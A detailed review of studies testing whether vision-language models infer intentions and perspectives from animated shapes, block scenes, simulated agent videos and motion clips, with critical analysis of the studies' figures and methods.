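Even for full-length clips, 4.3 is an unusually high average for intentionality. The five studies that Morales-Bader and colleagues compared had averages between 2.73 and 3.80 on the mental-state clips. Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Qwen 3.5 Plus fall within that range, and Claude Opus 4.7 is just below it. If one of those studies were the reference, the best models might not appear to attribute too little intention.

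There is better evidence that the models fall short on appropriateness. Healthy adults in Zunhammer and colleagues' study averaged about 2 out of 3 per clip, while the best of the nine models averaged 1.42. The stronger models may use the language of deliberate action about as much as some groups of people do, but their descriptions fit the clips less well.

The autistic average is also hard to interpret because appropriateness measures agreement with the clips' makers, who weren't autistic. *A cross-cultural examination of bi-directional mentalising in autistic and non-autistic adults* describes an experiment by Edey and colleagues in which autistic and non-autistic adults made their own triangle animations and then interpreted each other's. Both groups had similar trouble with the other group's animations. The low score in 2002 could therefore partly reflect a mismatch between the makers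 and the viewers.

Psychologists also disagree about the broader claim that autism involves a difficulty with theory of mind. The philosopher Travis LaCroix argued in 2026 that they should abandon the claim. A published reply, *Do autistic people have degrees of disability in 'theory of mind'?*, objects that he ignores many meta-analyses covering more than 40 years of research. Even if a model's scores matched the average for autistic people, that wouldn't show that it made mistakes for the same reason as anyone in that group.

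### Reversed stills, single stills and numbers

To find out what in the pictures the models were using, Zhang and colleagues ran two more versions of the test on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3. In one, they reversed the order of the 16 stills without telling the models, so the still numbered 1 came from the end of the clip. In the other, they showed a single still from the middle of the clip and told the models it came from a short silent animation. The table gives the four models' averages, with intentionality first and appropriateness second.

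| Clips | 16 stills in order | 16 stills reversed | One still |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental-state | 2.65, 1.08 | 2.56, 1.06 | 1.96, 0.73 |
| Goal-directed | 1.96, 1.83 | 1.96, 1.67 | 1.98, 1.25 |
| Random | 0.98, 2.19 | 0.81, 2.35 | 1.48, 1.00 |

Reversing the order of the stills barely changed the scores. On the mental-state clips, intentionality fell by 0.09 and appropriateness by 0.02. The researchers conclude that the models are largely insensitive to the direction of time.

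The intentionality scores are weak evidence for this, because people's scores might not change much either. Viewers of the reversed 1944 film still described human actions, even though their stories changed. If reversing an animation makes the blue triangle chase the red one instead of the other way round, a description of the chase still scores 3.

A change in the story should affect appropriateness, because the judges compare each description with the original plot. But on the mental-state clips, the models already scored about 1 out of 3, so their scores could not fall much. Reversal shouldn't matter on the random clips, where the shapes drift about whether the stills run forward or backward. That leaves the goal-directed clips, where appropriateness fell from 1.83 to 1.67. This drop is small and rests on only 16 descriptions of the reversed stills, since four models described four clips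 once each. The models probably make little use of the order of the stills, but this control can't establish that without people's scores on the same reversed stills.

When shown one still instead of 16, the four models kept about three quarters of their intentionality score on the mental-state clips. Their single-still score was almost exactly the same, 1.98, on the goal-directed clips, and 1.48 on the random ones. They seem to have described some deliberate action whatever the still showed, rather than recognising coaxing or mocking. The name of the test may have little to do with this, since the stills show two triangles and, in some clips, an enclosure, and a model could easily suppose that one triangle is approaching or following the other.

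The models distinguished the clips much better with all 16 stills. The gap in intentionality between mental-state and random clips grew from 0.48 to 1.67, because the models attributed more intentionality to the mental-state clips and less to the random ones. Appropriateness on the random clips more than doubled. The additional stills may have helped by showing, for example, how often the triangles were close together, which differs between the kinds of clip and doesn't depend on the order of the stills.

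Small differences in this table may not be reliable, because the study's figures don't quite agree. For these four models, the individual scores on the mental-state clips average 2.44 for intentionality and 0.96 for appropriateness. The comparison with the reversed stills gives 2.65 and 1.08, supposedly from the same descriptions. The discrepancy in intentionality is more than twice the effect of reversing the stills.

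Zhang and colleagues also tested all nine models on the same grids without the numbers in the corners. In this test, no model's median intentionality scores followed the human order, with mental-state clips highest and random clips lowest. Five models had followed that order when the grids were numbered: Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.0 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5 and Qwen 3.5 Plus.

The average intentionality score on the mental-state clips rose only from 2.25 to 2.31, so the improvement is smaller than it sounds. Many of the medians had been tied, and a tie didn't count as the right order. GPT-5.5's medians on the three kinds of clip went from 2, 2 and 1 to 3, 2 and 1, so it did attribute more intentionality to the mental-state clips. Claude Opus 4.7's median stayed at 3 on those clips, and it reached the right order because its median on the goal-directed clips fell from 3 to 2.

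The researchers think the numbers helped because the five models had trouble working out the order of the stills. This fits poorly with the reversal result, since numbering the stills backwards should then have done some harm. Perhaps the numbers mainly helped the models recognize that the picture showed 16 moments of one scene rather than 16 separate scenes. Testing the numbers in a random order would help distinguish these explanations.

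### The Director Task

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the same nine models could take account of what someone else can see. In the Director Task, which the psychologist Boaz Keysar and colleagues introduced in 2000, a person follows instructions from a "director" who can't see everything on the table.

In the models' version, a picture shows coloured blocks with the director on the far side of a table. A partition hides one block from the director. Suppose there is a small, a medium and a large block, and the large one is hidden. When the director asks for the largest block to be moved, the right choice is the medium one, because it is the largest the director can see. Choosing the large block is called an egocentric error.

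Across the 12 such scenes, the models correctly identified which blocks the director could see 71 per cent of the time. When asked which block to move, without being allowed to reason in writing first, they were right only 12 per cent of the time and made the egocentric error in 78 per cent of cases. Almost all of those correct answers came from Gemini 3.0 Pro, which got all 12 scenes right. Claude Opus 4.7 got one right, and the other seven models got none.

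The failures don't come from misunderstanding "largest" or failing to see the blocks. The researchers repeated the task with seven of the models after removing the partition, and again with the director on the model's side of the table. In both versions, the right answer was the largest or smallest block in view, and every model got at least 11 of 12 right.

Several models did much better when, immediately before choosing a block, they had to say which ones the director could see. Gemini 3.5 Flash went from 0 to 12, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 went from 0 to 10. GPT-5.4 stayed at 0. Most of the models that failed could therefore use the director's view, but only did so when the question drew attention to it.

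The researchers cite a version of the task in which adults reached for the hidden object 24 per cent of the time and children with an average age of six 52 per cent. The models' 78 per cent is higher than both, though the models were answering a question about a picture rather than reaching for an object.

The "dissociation" in the study's title means that a model can resemble one group of people on one test and a different group on the other. To measure resemblance on the Director Task, Zhang and colleagues took the proportion of correct answers about what the director sees and subtracted the proportion of correct block choices. The difference is about 0.44 for typical adults and 0.34 for autistic adults. Eight models were closer to typical adults on this measure but closer to autistic adults on the triangles.

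This result depends heavily on the measure. Typical adults have the larger difference of the two groups, so any model with a very large difference counts as closer to them. Claude Opus 4.7 has a difference of 0.83, nearly twice theirs, because it could usually say what the director saw but almost never used that knowledge. Kimi K2.6 looks the most like a typical adult of all nine, with a difference of 0.42, because it answered only five of the 12 questions about the director's view correctly and never chose the right block. Gemini 3.0 Pro made no mistakes, so its difference is 0 and it counts as closer to the autistic adults. The researchers acknowledge that this classification is an artefact, but the same problem affects the other eight.

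When the researchers added children and teenagers to the comparison, six of the models were closer to one of those younger groups. The researchers couldn't make this comparison for the triangles because they had no averages for children and teenagers.

Zhang and colleagues say that no earlier study had tested the same models on two such different theory-of-mind tasks. They describe *Vision Language Models See What You Want but not What You See* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2024) as testing only perspective-taking. But that study also tested whether models understand intentions, using cartoon animations and ambiguous everyday situations.

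Zhang and colleagues ranked the nine models on the triangles and the Director Task, using the measures above, and found a correlation of −0.19 between the two rankings. With only nine models, a rough 95 per cent range runs from −0.76 to 0.54, so the two abilities could be strongly related, unrelated or opposed. Gemini 3.0 Pro, the only model to pass the Director Task, was the fourth closest to typical adults on the triangles. Gemini 3.5 Flash was the closest on the triangles but failed all 12 scenes of the Director Task until the researchers had it state the director's view first.

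## The PHASE videos, where the shapes' goals are known

PHASE is a set of 500 short videos in the style of the Heider-Simmel film. Netanyahu, Shu and colleagues (2021) assigned goals to two shapes, and a simulator calculated how shapes with those goals would move. Researchers can therefore check an answer against the goal that produced the motion. The answer key for the Frith-Happé animations instead comes from what their makers meant to show, and the key for TriangleCOPA comes from what human raters agreed on.

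### How the simulator makes a video

Each video shows a red and a green trapezoid, which the researchers call agents. It also shows some walls, a coloured square in each corner, and two circles that the agents may be able to push or carry. The agents differ in size and strength, and each can see only part of the scene.

*Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics* (Ying, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists 36 possible goals. An agent's goal may be to reach one of the squares, move a circle to a square, get close to the other agent, or keep a circle or the other agent away from a square.

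A planning program breaks the goal into steps, such as finding the blue circle and then grabbing it. A physics engine calculates how objects move and collide when the agents act. In one example, the green agent has to move the blue circle to the red square but can't see the circle at first. It looks around and then searches the nearby part of the scene, because the planner penalizes longer distances.

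Ying and colleagues sort the videos into four types by how the two goals fit together.

| Type | The agents' goals | Example | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborative | The same goal | Both carry a circle to the yellow square | Friendly |
| Independent | Different goals that don't conflict | Each goes to a different square | Neutral |
| Competing | Conflicting goals for one object | Each pulls the blue circle towards a different square | Adversarial |
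| Opposing | One agent's goal is to stop the other | Red chases green, and green tries to get away | Adversarial |

None of the 36 goals is to change what the other agent thinks or feels. PHASE is therefore more like the goal-directed Frith-Happé clips than the mental-state ones, and a good score on it isn't evidence that a system can recognise coaxing.

The researchers also checked whether the simulated movement looked natural. Three people controlled the agents by keyboard, with goals like those in PHASE. Another 186 people watched either these videos or matching ones from PHASE, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely humans would be to behave that way. The human-controlled videos averaged 4.06 and the simulated ones 3.98.

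In a separate experiment, 130 people labelled the 100 videos that Ying and colleagues had set aside for testing. They chose from 23 kinds of interaction, including stalking, stealing, bullying and playing tug of war. They used every label at least once, and 18 of the labels were each chosen by at least half the viewers of at least one video. The agents' goals were about circles, squares and each other's position. Viewers saw bullying and stealing in their movements, although the simulator had no instruction to show either as such.

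### How often people get the goals right

For the main comparison, 200 people each watched ten of the test videos, so 20 people judged each video. They chose one goal for each agent from the list and said whether the agents' relation was friendly, neutral or adversarial. On average, they got 78 per cent of the goals and 89 per cent of the relations right. Guessing would get about 3 per cent and 33 per cent right.

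Ying and colleagues repeatedly split the viewers into two random halves and compared the halves' answers. The correlation was 0.92 for goals and 0.96 for relations, so the groups agreed closely even though individual viewers made mistakes.

People score even higher if we count only the most common answer for each video, because individual mistakes tend to cancel out. The 186 viewers in the test of natural movement also judged goals and relations, and their most common answers about the PHASE videos were right 97 per cent of the time for goals and 99 per cent for relations.

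"Human level" on goals could therefore mean either 78 or 97 per cent. The 78 is better for judging whether a model does as well as a person, because it describes a typical viewer. The 97 is a better guide to how much the videos reveal about the goals. Even a perfect observer might not reach 100 per cent, because an agent may never get the chance to show where it is going. Ying and colleagues note that when one agent blocks another, it is often unclear which square the blocked agent is trying to reach.

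### How SIMPLE infers a goal

SIMPLE (SIMulation, Planning and Local Estimation), introduced with PHASE in 2021, is a program that looks for the goals that would have produced the observed movement. Each of its hypotheses covers the whole situation, such as that the red agent is taking the blue circle to the yellow square, the green agent is trying to stop it, and red is stronger than green.

The program works as follows:

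1. It starts with 15 hypotheses, favouring goals that the agents reached or moved towards.
2. For each hypothesis, it runs a simulation from the opening positions and records how everything would move.
3. It measures how far the simulated positions are from the real ones at each moment.
4. It picks out a stretch of the video, usually one where the simulation went badly wrong, and uses that stretch to propose a new hypothesis. It then decides whether to replace the old one.

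It goes through six rounds of this. If D is the total distance between the simulated and real positions over the whole video, the program sets the probability of the real movement under a hypothesis in proportion to

e^(−0.05 × D).

Suppose D is 20 for one hypothesis and 60 for another. The formula gives e^(−1), or 0.37, for the closer match and e^(−3), or 0.05, for the other. If the two were equally plausible beforehand, the closer match is now about seven times as probable. Finally, the program adds up the probabilities of all the hypotheses that include a particular goal. The probability can therefore be split between two goals, as the answers of a group of viewers can be.

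In Netanyahu and colleagues' original test, SIMPLE got 87 per cent of goals and 88 per cent of relations right. In the 2026 comparison, its accuracy on relations didn't differ significantly from people's for any of the four types of video, and the same was true of its accuracy on goals for three of them. SIMPLE is roughly as accurate as a typical viewer, but less accurate than the most common human answer.

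But SIMPLE has two large advantages over a person. It receives the exact position of every shape, so it doesn't have to find them in the picture. It also tests its hypotheses with the kind of planner and physics engine that generated the videos, while a person has to rely on a general sense of how agents and objects behave. SIMPLE's scores are good evidence that the movement contains enough information to recover most of the goals, but they don't show that a program could recover them from the video itself.

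SIMPLE estimates the agents' strength with a small neural network trained on PHASE videos, so Ying and colleagues aren't quite right to say that it works without training.

### Gemini, SocialGNN and a tug of war

The only vision-language model in the 2026 comparison was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model that Zhang and colleagues used to choose their picture format. It received the video itself, an explanation of the shapes and walls, and the list of 36 goals. It had to list the ten most likely goals for each agent and assign probabilities to those goals and to the three relations. Its top choice counted as its answer.

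Gemini was less accurate than people, and Ying and colleagues single out its low accuracy on the competing videos. They also compared the probability Gemini gave each answer with the proportion of viewers who chose it. The correlation was below 0.6, while SIMPLE's was 0.82 for goals and 0.78 for relations.

The correlation for goals may partly result from the format. The instructions included a sample answer with probabilities of 0.12 and 0.11, which could have led Gemini to spread its probabilities across many goals. If every viewer chose the right goal, and a model gave that goal 0.12 and divided the rest equally among nine others, the model's top answer would be right but its correlation with people would be only about 0.35. Gemini's lower accuracy is therefore stronger evidence that it fell short.

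The reason Gemini 2.5 Pro fell short is less clear. Ying and colleagues suggest that vision-language models lack physical common sense, but Gemini may have missed some of the movement, which is a more general problem with these models. They ran it on its default settings and don't report how many frames a second it processed. Gemini 2.5 Pro is also several generations behind Google's current models.

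The other neural network in the comparison, SocialGNN, is given the position, speed, angle and size of every agent and circle in each frame, along with a list of which ones are touching, so it doesn't have to find the shapes in a picture. Malik and Isik (2023) built it to classify the relation between two agents, in *Relational visual representations underlie human social interaction recognition*. Ying and colleagues extended it to predict goals as well.

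SocialGNN had particular trouble with the competing videos. It often classified the agents' goals as collaborative, and it got none of the relations right. When two agents play tug of war with a circle or cooperate to carry it to a square, both hold the circle and all three shapes move together. The list of contacts is identical in both cases, so the network has to tell them apart from the details of the motion.

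SIMPLE got 91 per cent of the relations right in these videos. Two simulated agents with a shared destination wouldn't keep dragging the circle back and forth, so the collaborative hypothesis fits badly. But SIMPLE got only 59 per cent of the goals right, compared with 76 per cent for people. In one video, the agents push the blue circle towards different squares, and green eventually steals it from red. SIMPLE identified red's goal but gave much of its probability for green to the goal of keeping the circle away from red's square, which would produce nearly the same movement.

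The figures for competing videos are imprecise. The 95 per cent range for SIMPLE's 59 per cent runs from 41 to 77, and the percentages would fit a test set with only 11 competing videos, in which SIMPLE got 13 of 22 goals and 10 of 11 relations right. Ying and colleagues also write that they trained SocialGNN on 500 videos, but PHASE has only 500, and they assigned 320 of them to training. The 500 is probably a slip. If it is correct, SocialGNN was also trained on the test videos, which makes its errors even more surprising.

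Ying and colleagues also tested a version of SIMPLE without the physics, which works from a list of simple facts, such as whether an agent is touching a circle or is close to a square. This version did well at recognising the neutral relation between agents in independent videos, but it got only 35 per cent of their goals right. A system can therefore correctly classify two agents as unrelated without identifying either one's goal.

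### From exact positions to pixels

The best result for a system that works from pixels is on the easier question, the relation between the agents. *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception* (Garcia and Isik, 2025, revised 2026) reports this result using V-JEPA 2.1, a model trained by prediction on large amounts of video. Unlike Gemini, which produces text, V-JEPA 2.1 turns a video into a list of numbers that a second program can use to sort videos into categories.

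Garcia and Isik first collected 49,484 human judgments about 250 ordinary video clips, each a three-second scene of two people interacting. They showed 245 people three clips at a time and asked which was the odd one out. They then adjusted the model so that clips people considered similar would get similar numbers.

None of those clips contained moving shapes. To test the model on PHASE, Garcia and Isik left it unchanged and trained a simple classifier to predict the relation from the model's numbers. They trained the classifier on 400 PHASE videos and tested it on the other 100. Malik and Isik describe those 100 as having wall layouts and goals that don't appear in the other 400.

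| System | Input | Relations correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SIMPLE | Exact positions | 83 |
| V-JEPA 2.1, adjusted to human judgments | Pixels | 81 |
| SocialGNN | Exact positions and contacts | 76 |
| V-JEPA 2.1, before adjustment | Pixels | 55 |
| VisualRNN | Exact positions | 48 |
| Agreement among people | Video | about 83 |

The adjustment raised V-JEPA 2.1's score by 26 points, too large a gain to be explained by chance with 100 videos. Its lead over SocialGNN is only five points, and the 95 per cent range for its score is 72 to 87, so it may be no better. But it reached a similar score from pixels, while SocialGNN received exact positions.

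According to Malik and Isik, who built VisualRNN as a comparison for SocialGNN, both systems receive the same exact positions. VisualRNN gets them as one long list, without the links between touching shapes. Garcia and Isik mistakenly describe it as working from raw pixels, so its 48 per cent is not an earlier result for pixel-based systems. Its low score is evidence that how a system organises information about the shapes matters, even when it doesn't have to find them. VisualRNN didn't improve when Malik and Isik added the contacts to its list.

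The 48 per cent also reflects less skill than it appears to. Garcia and Isik put chance at 33 per cent, but people's answers aren't evenly divided among the three relations. Across all 500 videos, always answering "friendly" would match the most common human answer 40 per cent of the time.

Garcia and Isik call the transfer to PHASE "zero-shot", which usually means a system has had no examples of the new task. This is true of the video model, but the classifier learned from 400 labelled PHASE videos. Gemini had no labelled examples. The results therefore don't show that V-JEPA 2.1 understands the animations better than Gemini does, especially since Garcia and Isik didn't ask about goals.

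The human judgments may also not have caused the improvement, since the adjusted model had extra training on clips of two people interacting. Garcia and Isik trained another copy on the same clips to match the similarity of written captions instead, and it did worse at predicting human similarity judgments. But they report PHASE results only for the model before and after training on human judgments. A PHASE score for the caption-trained copy would show how much the judgments contributed.

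### Being right and agreeing with people

The human figure of 83 per cent in the table probably measures how often viewers gave the most common answer, not how often they identified the relation correctly. Garcia and Isik credit both this figure and SIMPLE's 83 per cent to Netanyahu and colleagues, but that team's 2021 paper reported 99 per cent for people and 88 per cent for SIMPLE. The 83s more likely come from Malik and Isik's study, which treated people's most common answer as the correct one.

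Malik and Isik collected at least ten human ratings of each of the 500 videos and compared the most common rating with a label based on the social goals given to the simulator.

| Most common human answer | Simulator label: friendly | Simulator label: neutral | Simulator label: adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 114 | 80 | 4 |
| Neutral | 12 | 96 | 4 |
| Adversarial | 3 | 120 | 67 |

People's answers matched the simulator's labels on only 277 of the 500 videos, or 55 per cent. Nearly all the disagreement was over the 296 videos labelled neutral, 200 of which people called friendly or adversarial. A model that perfectly reproduced either the labels or people's answers would therefore disagree with the other on 223 videos.

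Viewers who see friends or enemies in a video labeled neutral may still have understood the agents' goals, as Malik and Isik's own example suggests. Suppose both agents want to take the blue ball to the green square. Neither has a goal about the other, so the simulator's label is neutral. A viewer who sees them carry the ball together and calls them friendly has correctly understood what both are trying to do, and disagrees with the label only about what to call it. In the random Frith-Happé clips, by contrast, some viewers see teasing where there is none.

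Ying and colleagues' definition would make this video friendly, because the agents share a goal. They count 200 of the 500 videos as friendly, 108 as neutral and 192 as adversarial. People's most common answers in Malik and Isik's study give almost the same totals (198, 112 and 190), while the simulator's labels in that study give 129, 296 and 75. Most of the apparent human error therefore probably came from how relations were defined. The agents' goals were set when each video was made, but researchers choose how to classify those goals as "friendly" or "adversarial".

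Goals are thus the better test of whether a system is right, but a correct answer about a goal can also be misleading. Suppose an agent is blocked halfway between two squares, and viewers split evenly over which one it is heading for. A model that names the assigned square with 99 per cent confidence is scored as fully correct, but it may have used a clue in the movement that people missed or just been lucky. If it is this confident on many such videos and nearly always right, luck is no longer a good explanation. It could still be relying on a quirk of the simulator, and testing it on the videos in which people controlled the agents would be a good way to check.

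A model can also agree with people and be wrong about the goal. If most viewers think green is chasing red when green is only heading for the same corner as red, a model that labels this "chasing" has reproduced a human mistake. The label is useful for predicting how people will interpret the animation, but not for finding out what the agent is pursuing. The same would apply to an AI agent whose goal its testers had set.

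Even a model that gives the same answers as people may reach them in a different way. SocialGNN matched people's judgments of relations fairly well without representing goals at all, while SIMPLE infers the goals and the relation together. In Malik, Kim and colleagues (2026), *Bottom-up and generative computations uniquely explain neural responses across the social brain*, 25 adults watched PHASE videos in a brain scanner. Each model accounted for some activity that the other didn't, both in a region involved in seeing social interactions and in one involved in thinking about mental states. The researchers had expected SocialGNN to match activity in the first region and SIMPLE to match activity in the second. SocialGNN's match was strongest in the early and middle parts of the videos, and SIMPLE's grew as the videos went on, although this comparison over time was exploratory. People may therefore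 get a quick impression of the relation from the movement and work out the goals as they watch more of the video.

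## Whether models can see the motion at all

A model can fail on animated shapes because it doesn't detect how they move, or because it follows the movement but doesn't interpret it as chasing or coaxing. Low scores on the Frith-Happé clips and PHASE fit either explanation. To tell which is right, researchers have to ask the model about the movement itself as well as what it means.

### Human actions shown as dots

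A point-light display shows a moving person only as a few dots, one on each main joint. People usually recognise the action within moments. Kadambi, Iacoboni and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Point-Light Biological Motion in Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested six vision-language models on 228 such clips made from recordings of real movement. In 158 of them, one person does something such as sweep the floor or do jumping jacks. In the other 70, two people interact, for example by shaking hands or quarrelling.

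The models received eight consecutive frames from the middle part of each clip. They chose among three answers, once for the action and once for the intention behind it. The table shows the percentage of answers they got right.

| Model | One person: action | One person: intention | Two people: action | Two people: intention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 41 | 37 | 26 | 34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 37 | 35 | 37 | 27 |
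| GPT-4o | 37 | 44 | 33 | 39 |
| GPT-5 | 41 | 37 | 41 | 33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29 | 31 | 41 | 48 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 37 | 46 | 27 | 34 |
| Average | 37 | 38 | 34 | 36 |
| Guessing | 33 | 33 | 33 | 33 |

The human baseline is about 93 per cent, but it comes from only two people.

Seven of the 24 scores are below chance, although Kadambi and colleagues write that all the models beat it. Guessing would usually give a score between 26 and 41 per cent on the clips of one person and between 22 and 44 per cent on the clips of two. Only GPT-4o's 44, Qwen2.5-VL's 46 and Gemini's 48 are clearly above those ranges.

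Even the scores of 44 and 46 per cent may not depend on the dots. Walking is the right answer for 16 of the 158 clips and dancing for 13, far more than for most actions. If the researchers drew the wrong answers evenly from their list of about 60 labels, a model would score about 44 per cent without looking at the frames if it chose "walk" or "dance" whenever it could and guessed otherwise.

The models scored slightly worse on actions than on intentions, which suggests that they couldn't make out what the figures were doing. If they had followed the movement and failed only at intentions, they should have scored much better on actions. The intention questions may have tested little more than recognizing actions, though, since both kinds of question drew on the same list of labels.

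The models also received very little input. At 30 frames a second, eight consecutive frames cover about a quarter of a second, and a jumping jack takes about a second. The paper's main text doesn't say whether the two people saw the same eight frames or the whole clip. If they saw the whole clip, part of the gap comes from the difference in input.

Point-light displays also require the viewer to see dots as a body, which animated triangles don't. *Embodiment in multimodal large language models* (2025) shows Gemini 2.0 describing a single still of a point-light figure as a constellation. Later Gemini versions recognised the body, but turning the picture by 20 degrees disrupted all the models shown. A model that can't assemble a body from dots might still follow a triangle, so the point-light scores probably overstate the difficulty of the Heider-Simmel film.

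### What sampled frames lose

Consecutive frames preserve the timing of a movement but cover only a moment of it. Most video systems instead spread a small number of frames over the whole clip. *OmniEncoder* (2026) gives the usual rate as one or two frames a second, compared with 25 a second for sound.

Suppose a red triangle and a blue triangle move right along a line, with blue in front. The table gives the positions of red and blue, in that order, for two animations.

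| Time in seconds | Moving together | Chasing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| 0.5 | 2, 4 | 0, 6 |
| 1 | 4, 6 | 4, 6 |
| 1.5 | 6, 8 | 4, 10 |
| 2 | 8, 10 | 8, 10 |

In one animation, the triangles move at the same steady speed and stay two units apart. In the other, the blue triangle darts away, the red one rushes after it and nearly catches it, and the blue one darts away again. A person could easily tell these animations apart.

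A model that receives one frame a second sees the shapes only at 0, 1 and 2 seconds, when their positions are the same in both animations, the chase and the steady glide. The frames don't show that in the chase blue always moves first, the gap keeps opening and closing, and each burst is twice as fast as the glide. The model therefore can't tell the two animations apart from these frames, however well it understands chasing.

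Sampling too few frames can reverse the apparent direction of motion. If a triangle moves clockwise around the house and covers three quarters of a lap between sampled frames, its positions also fit a quarter of a lap anticlockwise, which looks more likely because the path is shorter.

Sampling two frames a second would be enough to tell the two animations in the table apart, but it could be too slow for a faster chase. Zhang and colleagues used more widely spaced stills, which could have hidden this kind of movement. That would help explain why reversing the stills barely changed the scores.

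### Robots on video and in words

In *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human–Robot Interactions?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4 with people on 16 scenes in which a robot does something that may call for a response, such as dropping a box or driving between two people who are talking. People watched videos of the scenes and rated how far they agreed that the robot should take each of six actions, including apologising, explaining itself and asking for help.

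When GPT-4 read a written description of each scene, its ratings had an average correlation of 0.82 with people's. When GPT-4V was given video frames and a transcript of the speech instead, the correlation was 0.57, about the same as the older GPT-3.5 achieved from text.

As in the TriangleCOPA study, the model did better with words than with video. But here both versions got the same questions, and Wachowiak and colleagues also had the vision model describe each video. It described only half of them correctly, which is direct evidence that it often went wrong before it had to judge the robot's behaviour.

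When the robot reached its goal by a roundabout route or with awkward movements, the model mentioned only the success. It had received one frame every three seconds, an average of eight per video, so much of the awkwardness may have fallen between frames. The written version of one such scene explicitly describes the robot's "unnecessary and slow movements". Faster sampling would not have corrected another error, in which the model mistook a picture of an empty box for a successful grasp.

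Wachowiak and colleagues checked that the situations were still understandable from the sampled frames, so missing information is less likely to explain all the errors. But they already knew what each video was meant to show, and people who hadn't seen the videos would have provided a better check. The text and vision tests also used different releases of GPT-4, which could account for part of the difference between 0.82 and 0.57.

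GPT-4 was also fairly good at judging intentions from text rather than video. In another part of the study, it read short accounts of actions by robots or people, such as a security robot grabbing a fleeing pickpocket by the arm, and rated how intentional the actions were. Its ratings correlated 0.79 with people's, whether the account was about a robot or a person.

### Intentions in still pictures

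A still picture can show the result of an action without requiring the model to follow any movement. *Visual cognition in multimodal large language models* (Schulze Buschoff, Akata and colleagues, 2025) used such pictures for two tests of intuitive psychology. The five models tested, including GPT-4V and Claude 3 Opus, date from 2023 and early 2024, so the scores are out of date.

In one test, each picture shows which terrain an astronaut crossed and which care package the astronaut picked up. The model has to infer how hard each terrain is to cross and how valuable each package is. For example, if the astronaut takes a long detour around one terrain, that terrain is probably hard to cross.

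The researchers used a regression coefficient to measure how closely the models' answers followed people's. A coefficient of 0 means no relation. The coefficients for terrain ranged from −0.24 to 0.16. Claude 3 Opus had the highest coefficient for packages, 0.39.

The other test shows a red agent that has ten steps to reach a star and a blue agent that can push or pull boxes. The model has to say whether blue is trying to help or hinder red. Individual people's answers correlated with the human average at 0.93. The best model, a small one called Otter, reached 0.19. Claude 3 Opus scored −0.25, which means it tended to disagree with people.

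These results don't clearly show a failure to understand intentions, even though the task involved no movement. The models also struggled to count the boxes, although there were never more than three. A model that can't locate the boxes can't work out whether blue has blocked red's path. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues attribute part of the poor performance to basic vision.

### Direction that doesn't reach the answer

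The clearest evidence about movement alone comes from videos of one object moving steadily left, right, up or down. In *Which Way Did It Move?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked vision-language models to choose the direction from those four options, so guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

On plain shapes against artificial backgrounds, GPT-4o scored 47 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash 58. The largest Qwen2.5-VL model scored highest, at 70, and several other models were close to 25. A model that could tell horizontal from vertical movement but guessed between left and right, or up and down, would score 50, so a model can score well above chance and still have a serious weakness. Lee and colleagues attribute most of the above-chance results to biases in the models' answers.

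Lee and colleagues then looked for where one model, LLaVA-Video-7B, went wrong. It has a vision encoder, which turns the frames into numbers, and a language model, which uses those numbers to write an answer. They trained a simple classifier to predict the direction from the encoder's numbers, and it was right 99.8 per cent of the time. A similar classifier, using the numbers inside the language model just before it answered, was right about 95 per cent of the time. The model's own answers were right only 28 per cent of the time.

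The model therefore contained information about the direction of motion but didn't use it to choose an answer. The encoder may have recorded only where the shape was in each frame, without detecting movement itself, and the classifier could have derived the direction by comparing those positions.

Hints in the instructions, such as a grid of coordinates or a request to work out the location step by step, raised the score to 35 per cent at most. But after training on 100,000 artificial videos and questions, the model got 99.7 per cent right on new videos of plain shapes, even though the researchers had left its vision encoder unchanged. The model may have failed originally partly because its earlier training included too few relevant examples. Lee and colleagues estimate that fewer than 1 per cent of the examples in a large video training set require identifying the direction of movement.

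The improvement carried over only partly to harder videos. When cut-out photographs of objects moved across natural scenes, the trained model got 61 per cent right. Also training the model to predict the direction from the change between neighbouring frames raised this to 73 per cent.

The encoder may not preserve other kinds of movement. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026) applied the same kind of classifier to camera movement, again with four options. Using features from the encoder of a Qwen2.5-VL model, the classifier was right only 39 per cent of the time. Training the language model alone is unlikely to help much if the encoder hasn't kept the information.

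So a model can miss movement because the frames don't show it, the encoder loses it or the language model doesn't use it. An animated chase is harder than any of these direction tests, since the viewer has to track two shapes and compare their timing.

### Whether newer models have closed the gap

Models have made some progress on the direction test. With plain shapes, LLaVA-Video-7B, from 2024, scored close to chance, while a version of the more recent Qwen3-VL about half its size scored 67 per cent. But Qwen3-VL's score fell to 41 per cent when the same kinds of shape moved across natural scenes. Lee and colleagues describe the task as effortless for people but didn't report a human score, and they tested no leading commercial model released in 2026.

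Making models larger doesn't seem to be enough to match people. In *TimeBlind* (2026), a test of how well models understand changes over the course of a video, Qwen3-VL improved by 6.1 points when its size rose from 8 billion to 235 billion parameters, but it was still 72 points behind people. These models received one frame a second, so part of the gap may come from the low sampling rate. Letting models reason for longer before answering also helped, but not nearly enough to reach human scores.

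More frames don't always help, either. *Accuracy Without Grounding* (2026) compared models' answers after seeing a video with their answers after seeing a black screen. For the five openly available models in this part of the study, raising the frame rate from 8 to 24 frames a second didn't increase the benefit of seeing the video. Those models are older than the current leaders, and the questions may not have depended on fast movement. But *The Pulse of Motion* (2026) also found that models were poor at judging a video's true speed, even when they received 128 frames in order.

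*MotionInsight* (September 2026), the most recent evidence, found that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were worse at judging the movement in AI-generated videos when they received a whole clip than when they received it in short pieces. They may therefore be able to detect a brief movement but miss it in a longer video. In a mental-state clip, they could miss the small hesitation that makes a push look like coaxing.

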